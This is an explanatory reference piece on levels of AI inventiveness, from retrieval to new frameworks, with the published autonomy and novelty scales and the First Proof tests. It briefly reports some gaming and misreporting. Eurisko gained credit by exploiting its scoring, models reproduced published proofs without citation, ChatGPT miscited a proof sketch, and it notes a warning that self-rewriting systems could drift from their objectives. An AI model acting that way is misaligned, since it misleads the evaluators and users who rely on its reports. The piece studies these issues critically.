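# How far AI systems can invent their own methods: levels from reuse to new techniques

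## What separates reusing a technique from inventing one

AI systems now solve problems in mathematics, cryptography and software security that specialists had listed as unsolved. In each case, the system may have found a published answer that others had overlooked, or it may have used a technique, meaning a reusable way of solving a class of problems. That technique may be standard for the type of problem, borrowed from another field, or new.

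Reusing a technique and inventing one are hard to tell apart from outside. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists each one as open or solved. In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open questions into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that already contained the answer. Scientific American, drawing on a list started by the mathematician Terence Tao, later reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems from open to solved. The headline "AI solves Erdős problem" would have fitted all of them, but most of the help was literature search, and in many other cases the models had pieced together existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician.

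"The AI" in such stories is usually a model combined with a harness. The model is the trained network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. The harness is the software around the model, which gives it tools, memory, copies of itself and repeated attempts. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness calls the model repeatedly, carries out its tool requests and ends the run. Model and harness together make an agent. For example, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent in which one component writes a solution, another checks it and another revises it, repeating until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*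 explains. The distinction affects who gets credit for a technique, because if the people who built the harness wrote the technique into its instructions, the model did not come up with it.

Aletheia's checking component is a verifier, which is anything that decides whether a candidate answer is right, such as a software test, an expert reader or a proof checker. The most important proof checker here is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated, but the proof may not be new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes how, in one set of test problems, language models sometimes reached a solution by translating an earlier published proof line by line, including its notation, without citing it. Physics World also reports a complaint from the mathematician David Bessis that people can't always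 read the proofs Lean has accepted. A reader who can't follow a proof can't tell what technique it uses.

Contamination is the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data or search results. Feng and colleagues found that a problem Erdős posed in 1980, listed as open on Bloom's site, was nearly identical to a question in China's 2012 selection test for its Mathematical Olympiad team. A model that solves it may have worked out the answer or reproduced the exam solution, and the finished text can look the same either way. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to rule out direct copying in such cases. They concede that they cannot use the logs to rule out the model reproducing something it absorbed in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

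### A working scale

The scale below is this reference's own summary, a working tool and not a published standard.

| Level | Name | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Retrieval | Finds an answer that already exists in the literature or in training data |
| 1 | Reuse | Applies a known technique to a new problem of the technique's usual kind |
| 2 | Transfer | Brings known techniques, alone or combined, to a problem where nobody had used them |
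| 3 | New technique | Devises a tool absent from the published record that does work no known tool did |
| 4 | New framework | Creates concepts, questions or standards of success that others go on to use |

People have done all of these. In 1981 Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai published a paper on distances between points. An offhand remark in it answers one of Erdős's questions, though the Bannais apparently didn't know this. The mathematicians who found that remark decades later, while checking one of Aletheia's solutions, were doing retrieval. Published work that already contains a result or technique, as the Bannais' paper did, is called prior art.

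The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of reuse in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. The problem is to find how many subsets of the numbers 1 to n one can choose so that any two of them differ in at least n/3 elements. Anyone who has learned to try random choices finds this very easy, though Gowers says it looks impossible without that trick. Two random subsets differ, on average, in half the elements, and the chance that they differ in fewer than a third is exponentially small, so one can choose exponentially many subsets.

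Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, gives an example of transfer. In the 1950s, specialists in ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems, had no general way to tell whether two Bernoulli shifts (idealised versions of repeated coin-tossing or dice-rolling) were mathematically equivalent. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy, which Boltzmann and Gibbs had developed for statistical physics, redefined it for these abstract systems, and found that shifts with different entropies are never equivalent. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved the converse, that shifts with equal entropies are always equivalent.

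Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 belongs at level 3. He coded the formulas and proofs of arithmetic as numbers, so that arithmetic could express facts about its own proofs, and used this to show that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within the system. Évariste Galois's work belongs at level 4. Niels Henrik Abel had shown by 1824 that no general formula built from roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but this did not explain why some equations of that degree do have such solutions. Galois attached to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved using roots. Gangloff comments that Galois had produced a new kind of object rather than a new technique for solving equations. Whole branches of mathematics now start from that object.

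These placements are debatable. Lewis Bowen was still extending the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy to new classes of systems in 2010, and a grader who looked only at its later use might well put it at level 4. A short proof that Erdős published in 1947 presents the same difficulty and is simple enough to work through completely.

### Erdős's argument of 1947

Ramsey's theorem applies to a set of points in which every pair is joined by a red or blue line. With enough points, some group of k points will have all the lines between them in one colour, however the colours are chosen. The least number of points that guarantees this is called R(k). Gowers sets out a short argument that 2²ᵏ points are always enough, which is about a million for groups of 10.

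Erdős wanted the opposite bound, on how many points one can have and still avoid a single-coloured group. He proved that a suitable colouring exists without taking the obvious approach of designing one and checking it. Here is his argument for 32 points and groups of 10.

There are C(32,10) = 64,512,240 ways to pick 10 points out of 32. Any 10 points have 45 lines among them. Now toss a fair coin for every line. The chance that all 45 lines in a given group come up red is 2⁻⁴⁵, and the chance that they all come up blue is the same, so the group is single-coloured with probability 2 × 2⁻⁴⁵ = 2¹⁻⁴⁵, or about one in 17.6 trillion. Expected numbers add up even when the groups overlap, so the expected number of single-coloured groups in the whole picture is

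C(32,10) × 2¹⁻⁴⁵ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

This is an average over all possible colourings. Each colouring has a whole number of single-coloured groups, so if every colouring had at least one, the average would be at least 1. The average is far below 1, so at least one colouring has none, and therefore R(10) is greater than 32. This conclusion is certain, even though the reasoning uses coin tosses.

At most about one colouring in 270,000 can fail, so nearly every colouring of 32 points would work. The same argument holds up to 100 points, where the expected number is about 0.98, still below 1. At 101 points it rises to about 1.09, and the argument no longer works. Erdős's general statement is that R(k) is greater than 2 to the power k/2 for every k from 3 upwards, and this formula gives 32 for k = 10.

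None of the parts of Erdős's 1947 proof were new. He counted graphs, compared the number of bad ones with the total, and saw that some graphs must be left over. The paper does not use probability, and the probabilistic version is a later rewording of the same calculation. Tibor Szele had used a similar averaging argument in 1943, on a question about tournaments. A careful grader in 1947 would therefore have called Erdős's proof transfer (level 2), because it applied elementary counting to a problem where one would have expected a construction.

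A lecturer for MIT OpenCourseWare now introduces the same theorem as one of the earliest demonstrations of the probabilistic method, a description that depends on what came afterwards. Erdős returned to the idea in 1955, for a problem about sums of whole numbers. In 1959 he used it to show that there are networks with no short loops whose points still need many colours if neighbours must always differ. A random network of the right density nearly always has a few short loops, so Erdős chose one at random and then deleted the lines that formed them. Others took up the approach, and it became a standard tool. Gowers writes that the 1947 result is famous because it "opened the floodgates" to probabilistic arguments in combinatorics, not because it was difficult or settled an old question. On his account, readers learn a general principle from the proof, which is that when the best examples seem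 bound to be spread out evenly, it makes sense to try a random one.

Whether something is a transfer or a new technique is therefore partly a judgement that people make later. A technique is by definition reusable, and in 1947 there had been hardly any reuse of Erdős's idea to observe. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) offers a less vague test. It counts a new concept as a real addition if the concept saves more effort across a family of problems than it takes to state, and if it makes some problems solvable that previously were not with the same amount of searching. Erdős's idea passes easily, since the principle takes a sentence to state and Gowers's subset problem goes from seemingly impossible to nearly trivial. But applying the test requires knowing the family of problems, and in 1947 most of that family was not yet known. Cao and Yang stress that the full value of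 a new concept may become visible only after people have reused it.

The other half of the judgement, absence from the published record, also has a weakness, because nobody can search everything. In *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of AI-written proofs, Xie (2026) labels a device "new" when the search found no precedent, but warns that this does not prove the device came first. A grade can fall years later if someone finds a forgotten paper, or rise if the technique is reused successfully many times. A sensible grader dates the grade and says what the search covered.

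Under Xie's label, a device can also count as new even though all its parts are classical. In the Erdős case, a combination of schoolroom counting and a problem about colourings became one of the main techniques of a field. This counts against the common argument that AI systems cannot invent because they only recombine what they have absorbed. It does not count against Gangloff's more careful version, which concerns new kinds of object. He argues that current models are strongest at recombining and searching over existing building blocks, and that if this is all they do, new kinds of object such as Galois's groups are out of their reach in principle. He grants that whether this is all they do is an open empirical question.

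### Level, autonomy and significance

The level describes where a method came from. Reports of AI results often confuse it with autonomy and significance. Autonomy is how much the AI system chooses the problem, steers the work and checks the result without people. Significance is how much the result matters to its field, whatever technique produced it.

Significance and level come apart in both directions. Someone can devise a new technique to settle a question that nobody cared about. The 1947 proof leans that way, since the bound itself was a modest result and the method turned out to be the prize. Conversely, famous problems can fall to old methods. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer search for exceptions, and it found one:

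27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A conjecture almost two centuries old was dead, and the technique was trying cases until one worked.

Autonomy is also independent of inventiveness. An agent that runs unsupervised all night and returns with a reference to a 1981 paper has worked with great autonomy at level 0. Feng and colleagues, who rate autonomy and significance separately, gave several of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems their highest mark for autonomy and their lowest for significance. Work that is only partly autonomous can also be inventive. When Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo were working on a question about counting arrangements in networks, Aletheia produced a high-level plan containing the crucial ideas, and the two mathematicians worked out the rigorous proof. Anything inventive in the plan came from the agent, so a grade for the method should be based on the plan and not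 lowered because people wrote the proof.

### Why the difference matters for testing

If a system can only reuse known techniques, an evaluator can list those techniques and test the system on new problems for each one. The evaluator can then predict that the system can solve only problems that can be solved with the techniques it has mastered. People who have something to protect can use the list too. For example, a cipher designer can check a design against every known attack.

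Transfer makes the catalogue much longer. A hundred techniques form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each combination might work on a problem where nobody has tried it. Testing them all would take a lot of work, but an evaluator could still list them and test a sample. This doesn't work for a system that invents techniques, because the new ones aren't in the catalogue. If the system fails to solve a problem with every technique in the catalogue, that is only weak evidence that it can't solve the problem. Similarly, a design that resists every attack in the catalogue may still be vulnerable to a new one.

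Even for reuse, the catalogue is less precise than it sounds. Gowers observes that the important ideas of combinatorics are usually loose general principles rather than precise theorems, which makes them hard to write down as separate entries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which deals with AI in formal mathematics, sets further conditions for directly comparing discovery systems, including an agreed procedure for checking prior art, a common test of validity, an equal computing budget and the same rule for selecting candidates.

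Tests that fix the right answer in advance can also miss invention. Cao and Yang point out that an ordinary benchmark sets the task, the permitted form of an answer and the standard of success, so it is a weak test of whether a system can change any of them. Such a test can even penalise the answers it should detect. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a simulated flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen, and the automatic grader marked the attempt as a failure. Finding a loophole is far short of inventing a technique, but an evaluator testing for level 3 is also looking for good answers that the test's designers did not foresee, and this grader had no way to recognise them.

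## Published scales for grading autonomy and novelty

The working scale, from retrieval to new frameworks, records only where a method came from. Most of the other scales that researchers and companies have published for AI systems measure how well a system performs, how little help it needs, or how much its results matter. The few that deal with novelty draw heavily on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on kinds of creativity, which long predates today's language models.

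### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. An idea is "P-creative" (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever has it, and "H-creative" (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. When Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, solved an Erdős problem that a 1981 paper had already answered, the solution was at best P-creative.

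Boden describes three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had linked only indirectly, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within the rules of an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which was surprising but legal. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, but Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a closed ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

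*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates the three kinds as search operations. Combination changes where the material comes from, exploration changes the candidate solution within the current rules, and transformation changes the rules about which solutions are allowed.

Combination corresponds fairly well to transfer (level 2), and transformation to a new framework (level 4). New techniques (level 3) are harder to place because their classification depends on which rules count. Someone who devises a new tool for proving theorems normally leaves the axioms and the rules of proof alone, so the work is exploratory by those rules, but it is transformational if the rules that count are a field's habits about how to attack a problem. Boden concedes that there is no clear-cut border between the two. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to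 judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Her kinds are also not ranks. She thinks that most of the historically new work of professional scientists is exploratory, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring.

In 2009 Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three for computers, because programs could produce endless combinations but lacked the world knowledge that lets people tell an apt one from a pointless one. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. Feng and colleagues describe frontier models as much shallower than a specialist in any one subject but superhuman in breadth, and one of Aletheia's best results came from this breadth. To calculate "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry, it used tools from algebraic combinatorics that the mathematicians who posed the problem did not know. In 1998 Boden predicted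 in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* that AI would have less difficulty generating new ideas than evaluating them, and that prediction has held up better.

Some researchers think that transformation is out of reach for current systems. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent built on a language model could in theory invent actions that transform its conceptual space, but that it draws those actions from a probabilistic model of human language and so remains within human limits. The same reasoning would wrongly rule out Galois's invention of a new kind of mathematical object, because he also wrote in words and symbols that other people had supplied. The paper's better argument is that language models can't form original premises from sensory experience, though this matters more in chemistry than in pure mathematics. The paper also calls testing for transformational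 creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem, which makes its negative verdict hard to check.

### Three scales for AI in general

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rate performance and generality together. Above a level 0 for "No AI", the performance levels are:

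- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

The scale has two categories of generality, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, counted as superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 counted as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most tasks.

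Autonomy has its own six levels, from no AI (0) to AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent (1 to 5). Morris and colleagues point out that designers may prefer less autonomy than a system could handle, for example for safety or in education. Their first principle for defining AGI is to focus on capabilities, not processes. This is sensible for someone deciding what work a system can do, but it gives the same rating to a system that recalls an answer and one that invents a method if they perform equally well.

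OpenAI's scale includes a stage for invention. The company presented the scale's five stages to employees on 9 July 2024, according to PYMNTS, which cited a Bloomberg report. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as worded in an internal document: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Innovators, the fourth stage, are "AI that can aid in invention". OpenAI believed at the time that it was at the first stage and approaching the second.

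"Aid in invention" is a low bar, since a literature search that leads a mathematician to the right theorem would meet it. The order of the stages is also doubtful. OpenAI defines agents, stage three, as systems that can act for a user over several days. A system that couldn't do this might still propose an original idea in a single reply, which would make it an innovator that had skipped a stage.

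The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published capability indicators for nine areas, each with five levels. Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi wrote the creativity scale, drawing partly on Boden. At level 1, a system produces useful imitations of human work. At level 2, its output is also novel. At level 3, its output is also surprising and may integrate ideas from several domains. At level 4, the system can refine its work and adapt it to context about as well as the general population. At level 5, it has its own intentions and its output introduces new paradigms.

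From level 4 upwards, the scale mainly grades intention, self-assessment and adaptability, so a higher level does not always mean more inventiveness. For example, a good wedding speech is a level 4 task, while winning a video game by an unexpected strategy is level 3.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI creativity at level 3 as of November 2024, with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that found surprising strategies in board games. Language models are typically rated at level 2, on the grounds that they cannot produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge. This rating predates the Erdős solutions of 2025 and 2026. It was not entirely settled even then, because the chapter on the creativity scale also mentions surprise as a quality of recent foundation models.

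The OECD assigns a system a level only if it consistently and reliably shows most of the abilities described for that level. A system that fails nine times and devises a new technique on the tenth attempt would get little credit, although that attempt would belong at level 3 of the working scale.

### Autonomy against significance

Feng and colleagues needed a scale for their own results with Aletheia, including its run over the Erdős problems. They took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation but gave mathematics two axes. One is autonomy, with three grades:

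- H, primarily human: people supply the core mathematics, and the AI does minor work such as literature search or routine proofs that the authors could have written.
- C, collaboration: people and AI both contribute something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people may pose the question, correct small inaccuracies and write the paper.

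The grade is still H if a conversation with an AI system leads a mathematician to the key idea but the system makes no mathematical contribution. The team also proposes "human-AI interaction cards" to document who supplied which step.

The other axis is mathematical significance. The table gives the criteria and the placements that Feng and colleagues made in March 2026.

| Significance | Criterion | Their own results |
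|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad contest or an exercise for doctoral students | A0: Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 |
| 1: Minor novelty | A new result, but with techniques and novelty below the standard of a professional research paper | A1: Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: Publication grade | Publishable in a research journal in good standing | A2: the eigenweights paper. C2: a generalisation of problem 1051; Lee and Seo's paper on counting arrangements in networks. H2: a paper on algorithms for decision-making under uncertainty; a paper on "arithmetic volumes" |
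| 3: Major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals | None |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

The team knew of no autonomous result, from any laboratory, that had come close to level 3. Level 2 is deliberately wide enough to cover the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential ones, because the team saw no other way to avoid disputes about ranking human work. They therefore warn that a grade of A2 or C2 is not a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. They also insist that only experts in a problem's own area can assign the significance level.

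The words "novelty" and "techniques" in the lower rows could mislead, because a result's grade depends on how much it matters as mathematics. From level 2 upwards, the test is essentially where the result could be published. The list even includes a rediscovery, problem 935, for which the team's checkers found an independent solution in the literature. The eigenweights paper gets a 2 on one scale because it is publishable, and a 2 on the other because it brought tools from one field to a question in another.

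A paper graded H can also contain an inventive step by the AI. The algorithms paper in the H2 group needed a bound from number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano had obtained one with Siegel's Lemma, a theorem with no obvious connection to the question. Aletheia then found an independent argument, also based on Siegel's Lemma, that gave a better bound than any other person or system had achieved. The paper gets an H because the argument was a small part of it and, in the team's judgement, the human authors could have supplied it. If Aletheia had produced the same argument as a separate paper, the grade could have been an A.

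Feng and colleagues comment on technique, but not as part of the scale. They write that their successes seem to come from clever technical manipulation or vast knowledge retrieval rather than from what mathematicians would consider genuine creativity, although they admit that creativity is subjective.

### A ladder for changing concepts and standards

Cao and Yang's scale, published in July 2026, comes closer to grading invention. It grades systems by whether they can change their own standard of success and their own "vocabulary", meaning the concepts and operations in which they can write down a solution.

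| Level | What the system does | Vocabulary | Verifier | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Searches directly for an answer | Fixed | No automatic feedback loop | Standard chat assistants, basic tool-using agents |
| L1 | Generates candidates, checks them and improves them in a loop | Fixed | Fixed, supplied by people | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, coding agents with tests, theorem provers with proof checkers |
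| L2 | Searches with new local abstractions or over varied research plans | Partly its own | Supplied by people | DreamCoder, The AI Scientist, autonomous laboratory agents |
| L3 | Changes both the concepts and the criteria | Its own | Its own | None |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use a language model to write programs, score the programs automatically, and build on the best ones. Such systems can make real discoveries, but in Cao and Yang's view they make them within a space that people have defined. DreamCoder goes a step further. After solving a batch of small programming tasks, it looks for recurring fragments of code, turns them into named functions, and uses them to solve later tasks.

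#### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Two shortfalls separate current systems from L3. Cao and Yang call the first the vocabulary gap. Systems recombine concepts from their training data, but seldom identify the need for a new concept on their own, create it and keep it. As a thought experiment, Cao and Yang ask whether a model with no training in mathematics that is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people would form the concept of number and reuse it later. They say no current system does this, but they don't report testing it.

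The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Sometimes the only problem is delay, as with a drug that may need years of clinical trials even though everyone knows what success would be. Judging is harder when the concept itself creates the tasks and standards by which people will later judge it. Cao and Yang mention entropy, whose value lay in theories and technologies that did not exist when physicists introduced it, so no fixed test from before then could have scored it correctly.

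DreamCoder narrows the vocabulary gap in a small domain, but people still supply its tasks and tests. Letting a system control its own tests is risky, as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko showed in the early 1980s. Eurisko could revise its rules of thumb, including the ones that judged which ideas were worth pursuing, and some rules gained credit by exploiting the scoring.

Lenat's earlier program, AM, appeared to invent mathematical concepts by changing small pieces of code. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this apparent creativity came from the programming language, in which random changes often happened to mean something mathematical. Cao and Yang conclude that an evaluator should check how performance changes when the concept is removed, rather than rely on the impression that something new has emerged.

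#### Working through their test

Cao and Yang's test for a useful new concept, which Erdős's idea of 1947 passed, asks for a net saving across a family of tasks (the first condition) and for access to tasks that were unsolvable before (the second). In symbols, the first condition is

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f).

Here π is the new concept and L(π) is the length of its description. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search of fixed effort can find without the concept, and L′(f) is the length of the shortest solution it can find with the concept. Σ is the sum over all tasks in the family.

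Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a solution of length 100, so the total is 1,000. A new concept takes 150 to describe and shortens every solution to 60. The new total is 150 + 10 × 60 = 750, so the concept is worth adding. With only three tasks, the total would rise from 300 to 330, but with four it would fall from 400 to 390. The same concept can therefore become worth adding once people find one more use for it.

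The first condition has a flaw because Cao and Yang set the length of an unsolved task to infinity. If an eleventh task was unsolvable before and has a solution of length 80 with the concept, the old total is infinite and any finite new total is smaller. A concept a million units long that shortened none of the ten old solutions and served only to solve the eleventh task would therefore pass both conditions. If the family contains a task that stays unsolvable, both totals are infinite and no concept can pass.

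The remedy is to apply the first condition only to tasks that are solvable both before and after. In the example, that leaves the original ten tasks, so the comparison is again 750 against 1,000, and the eleventh task counts only towards the second condition. This is a little harsh on a concept that makes new problems solvable but shortens no old ones, since its own 150 would raise the total for the ten old tasks to 1,150. An evaluator would have to decide separately whether the new problems justify the increase.

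#### Why L3 is empty

To reach L3, a system would have to detect that its current concepts keep failing, select the failures worth pursuing, invent a concept, store it, reuse it in other areas and revise its own standards. A helpful abstraction formed during one conversation doesn't count if the model loses it when the conversation ends. Cao and Yang found no general AI system that clearly does all this, and they do not expect larger models or longer searches to be enough. They also warn that a system able to rewrite its own standards, as L3 requires, could drift from its original objectives and be hard to constrain.

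They grade systems and set-ups, while the working scale grades methods. A theorem prover connected to a proof checker is at L1 because its verifier is fixed. But proof checkers such as Lean accept new definitions as long as the reasoning from them is valid, so the set-up doesn't prevent an L1 system from introducing a new technique. The lack of any system at the top level is therefore not evidence that AI systems haven't introduced new techniques.

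L3 is also a hard standard for any single mind to meet. Cao and Yang observe that human science partly gets around the verifier gap because many researchers follow their curiosity and the community gradually discovers which concepts were fruitful. For example, Galois did not have to establish by himself that groups would be worth keeping.

### Levels of scientific autonomy

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026), Ross King proposes six levels for how much of the scientific process a machine can run, defined by how much people intervene. King's team built Adam, a robot that forms and tests hypotheses about yeast genes.

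At level 0 the AI is an ordinary tool that runs the calculations or searches people request. At level 1 it performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At level 2 it links several tasks and may propose hypotheses, but people regularly step in to select, approve and pass on information. At level 3 it chooses experiments, runs them and updates its model in a closed loop, but people fix the question. At level 4 it runs a research programme and sets its own sub-questions within a broad field, while people decide the goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. At level 5 it identifies important problems, creates new concepts and experimental methods, and carries out long programmes without human intervention in the discovery process.

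King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, significance and risk. He writes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. His top level does not fully keep to this separation, because it also requires the ability to create concepts and methods. A machine that worked for years without supervision but used only standard methods would meet the requirement on human intervention and fail the one on invention.

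King does not think any existing system matches the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People usually choose a system's domain and largely fix its instruments, the language of its hypotheses and its permitted actions in advance.

### Where the scales conflict

The table matches each scale to the working scale. The matches are approximate.

| Scale | What it measures | Nearest match on the working scale | Its authors' placement of AI systems |
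|---|---|---|---|
| Boden's kinds of creativity | How an idea departs from earlier ones | Combinational: 2. Exploratory: 1, sometimes 3. Transformational: 4, sometimes 3 | No ranking |
| Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues | Performance, generality and, separately, autonomy | None | Emerging AGI (September 2023) |
| OpenAI's stages | General progress towards AGI | "Innovators" could include anything from 0 to 4 | Stage 1, approaching 2 (July 2024) |
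| OECD creativity scale | Value, novelty and surprise, then intention and adaptability | 1 and 2: reuse. 3: transfer. 4: none. 5: new framework | Level 3; language models typically 2 (November 2024) |
| Two-axis scale, by Feng and colleagues | Autonomy and mathematical significance | None | Up to A2, C2 and H2 (March 2026) |
| Ladder, by Cao and Yang | Control over concepts and verifier | L0 and L1: mostly 0 to 2. L2: part of 3. L3: 4 | Up to L2 (July 2026) |
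| Scientific autonomy, by King | Freedom from human intervention | 0 to 4: none. 5: includes 3 and 4 | None equal to a first-rate human scientist (August 2026) |

The same level number can mean very different things on different scales. The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the code and writes up the results, is at L2 on Cao and Yang's ladder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey with its own levels from L0 to L4, puts it at L4 because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also uses L0 to L4 but puts the program at L2, among systems whose work people still have to verify. King judges the program's insights to be largely incremental and tightly bounded by the code it starts from. All four assessments can be right, because the program runs a long loop without help, but people can't yet rely on its output and its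 ideas are modest. It is therefore high on one kind of autonomy and low on novelty.

Sources also disagree about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials and learns from its results. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites it as a demonstration of level 5, full autonomy. King's definitions would put it at level 3, because people chose the materials domain it works in. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which repeats the autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues, states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. "Full autonomy" can mean that nobody has to touch the equipment or that nobody has to choose the question, and a scale is of little use to an evaluator unless it specifies which.

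A single autonomy grade can be too coarse even for one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a mathematics and search model, rates how independently AI worked on each part of building it. Running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, where the AI plans and carries out work within goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, the tasks that leave the most room for a new technique, was at L2 and never rose above L3.

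## Controlled tests on unpublished problems and blind ratings of research ideas

A grade on the working scale means little if the system may have seen the answer before. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tries to rule this out by setting problems that a mathematician has solved but not yet made public. In 2026 it gave AI systems three batches of ten such problems to test whether they could find a method for a given question. To test whether AI systems can think of something new to try, other researchers have asked experts to rate the novelty of research ideas without telling them whether each idea came from a person or an AI system.

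### The first batch

For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research in early February and kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger one, and all ten had proofs of about five pages or less. Anyone could try any AI system on them, with full internet access, for about a week. The organisers did not grade the answers or check how much people had helped the systems, and wrote that the set was not yet a benchmark.

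As a baseline, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, two of the strongest public models at the time, answered the questions without any follow-up. The models got only questions 9 and 10 right. Some failures came from applying a standard technique where it did not help. Question 3 asked for a random process that settles into a certain distribution, and ruled out processes whose steps are defined by that distribution's formula. The models offered the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method that works for any distribution but uses that formula.

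OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at the ten First Proof problems with an internal model still in training. OpenAI believes that at least five of the ten proofs are probably correct. It initially counted its proof for question 2 as well, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand some proofs after expert feedback, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI concedes that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

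Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia did slightly better. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits it with six solutions, including a disputed one that five of the seven experts consulted accepted. OpenAI's model and Aletheia succeeded on partly different questions, so together they at least partly solved as many as eight.

Such disputes are hard to avoid because a wrong proof at this level can look convincing. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares two proofs that Aletheia wrote for question 7. One is valid, and the other contains a fatal error so well hidden that GPT-5.4 had difficulty stating it precisely.

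The first batch also showed that withholding an answer doesn't fully prevent contamination. Martin Hairer had already posted a short sketch of the proof for question 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT found it and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Tammy Kolda's question 10 asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations, and the best AI answer was faster than her own. Kolda then searched for its main idea and found it in an earlier paper, which the AI had not cited. The AI's answer to her question was new but used an existing technique, so it counts as reuse or transfer, depending on how far the earlier paper's problem was from hers.

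### The second batch

The organisers ran the next round themselves, and *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules in detail. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed "a nonstandard insight" and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before seeing any AI solution, each contributor also wrote a statement about what was new in the human proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. These statements are unusually useful for grading methods because the contributors had already recorded what they considered inventive.

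The contributors then tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit and an agreement that the providers would not keep the data. Two candidate problems were dropped because their answers followed quickly from existing literature. The models solved none of the remaining ten. The final scores therefore come only from problems that good models had already failed to solve, so they probably understate how well the systems would do on an ordinary sample of lemmas.

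Four systems took part. Each got 24 hours, limited internet access and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions, with two or three assigned to each, and knew the systems only by animal code names. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees were asked to treat an error as minor if a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. A correct proof could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

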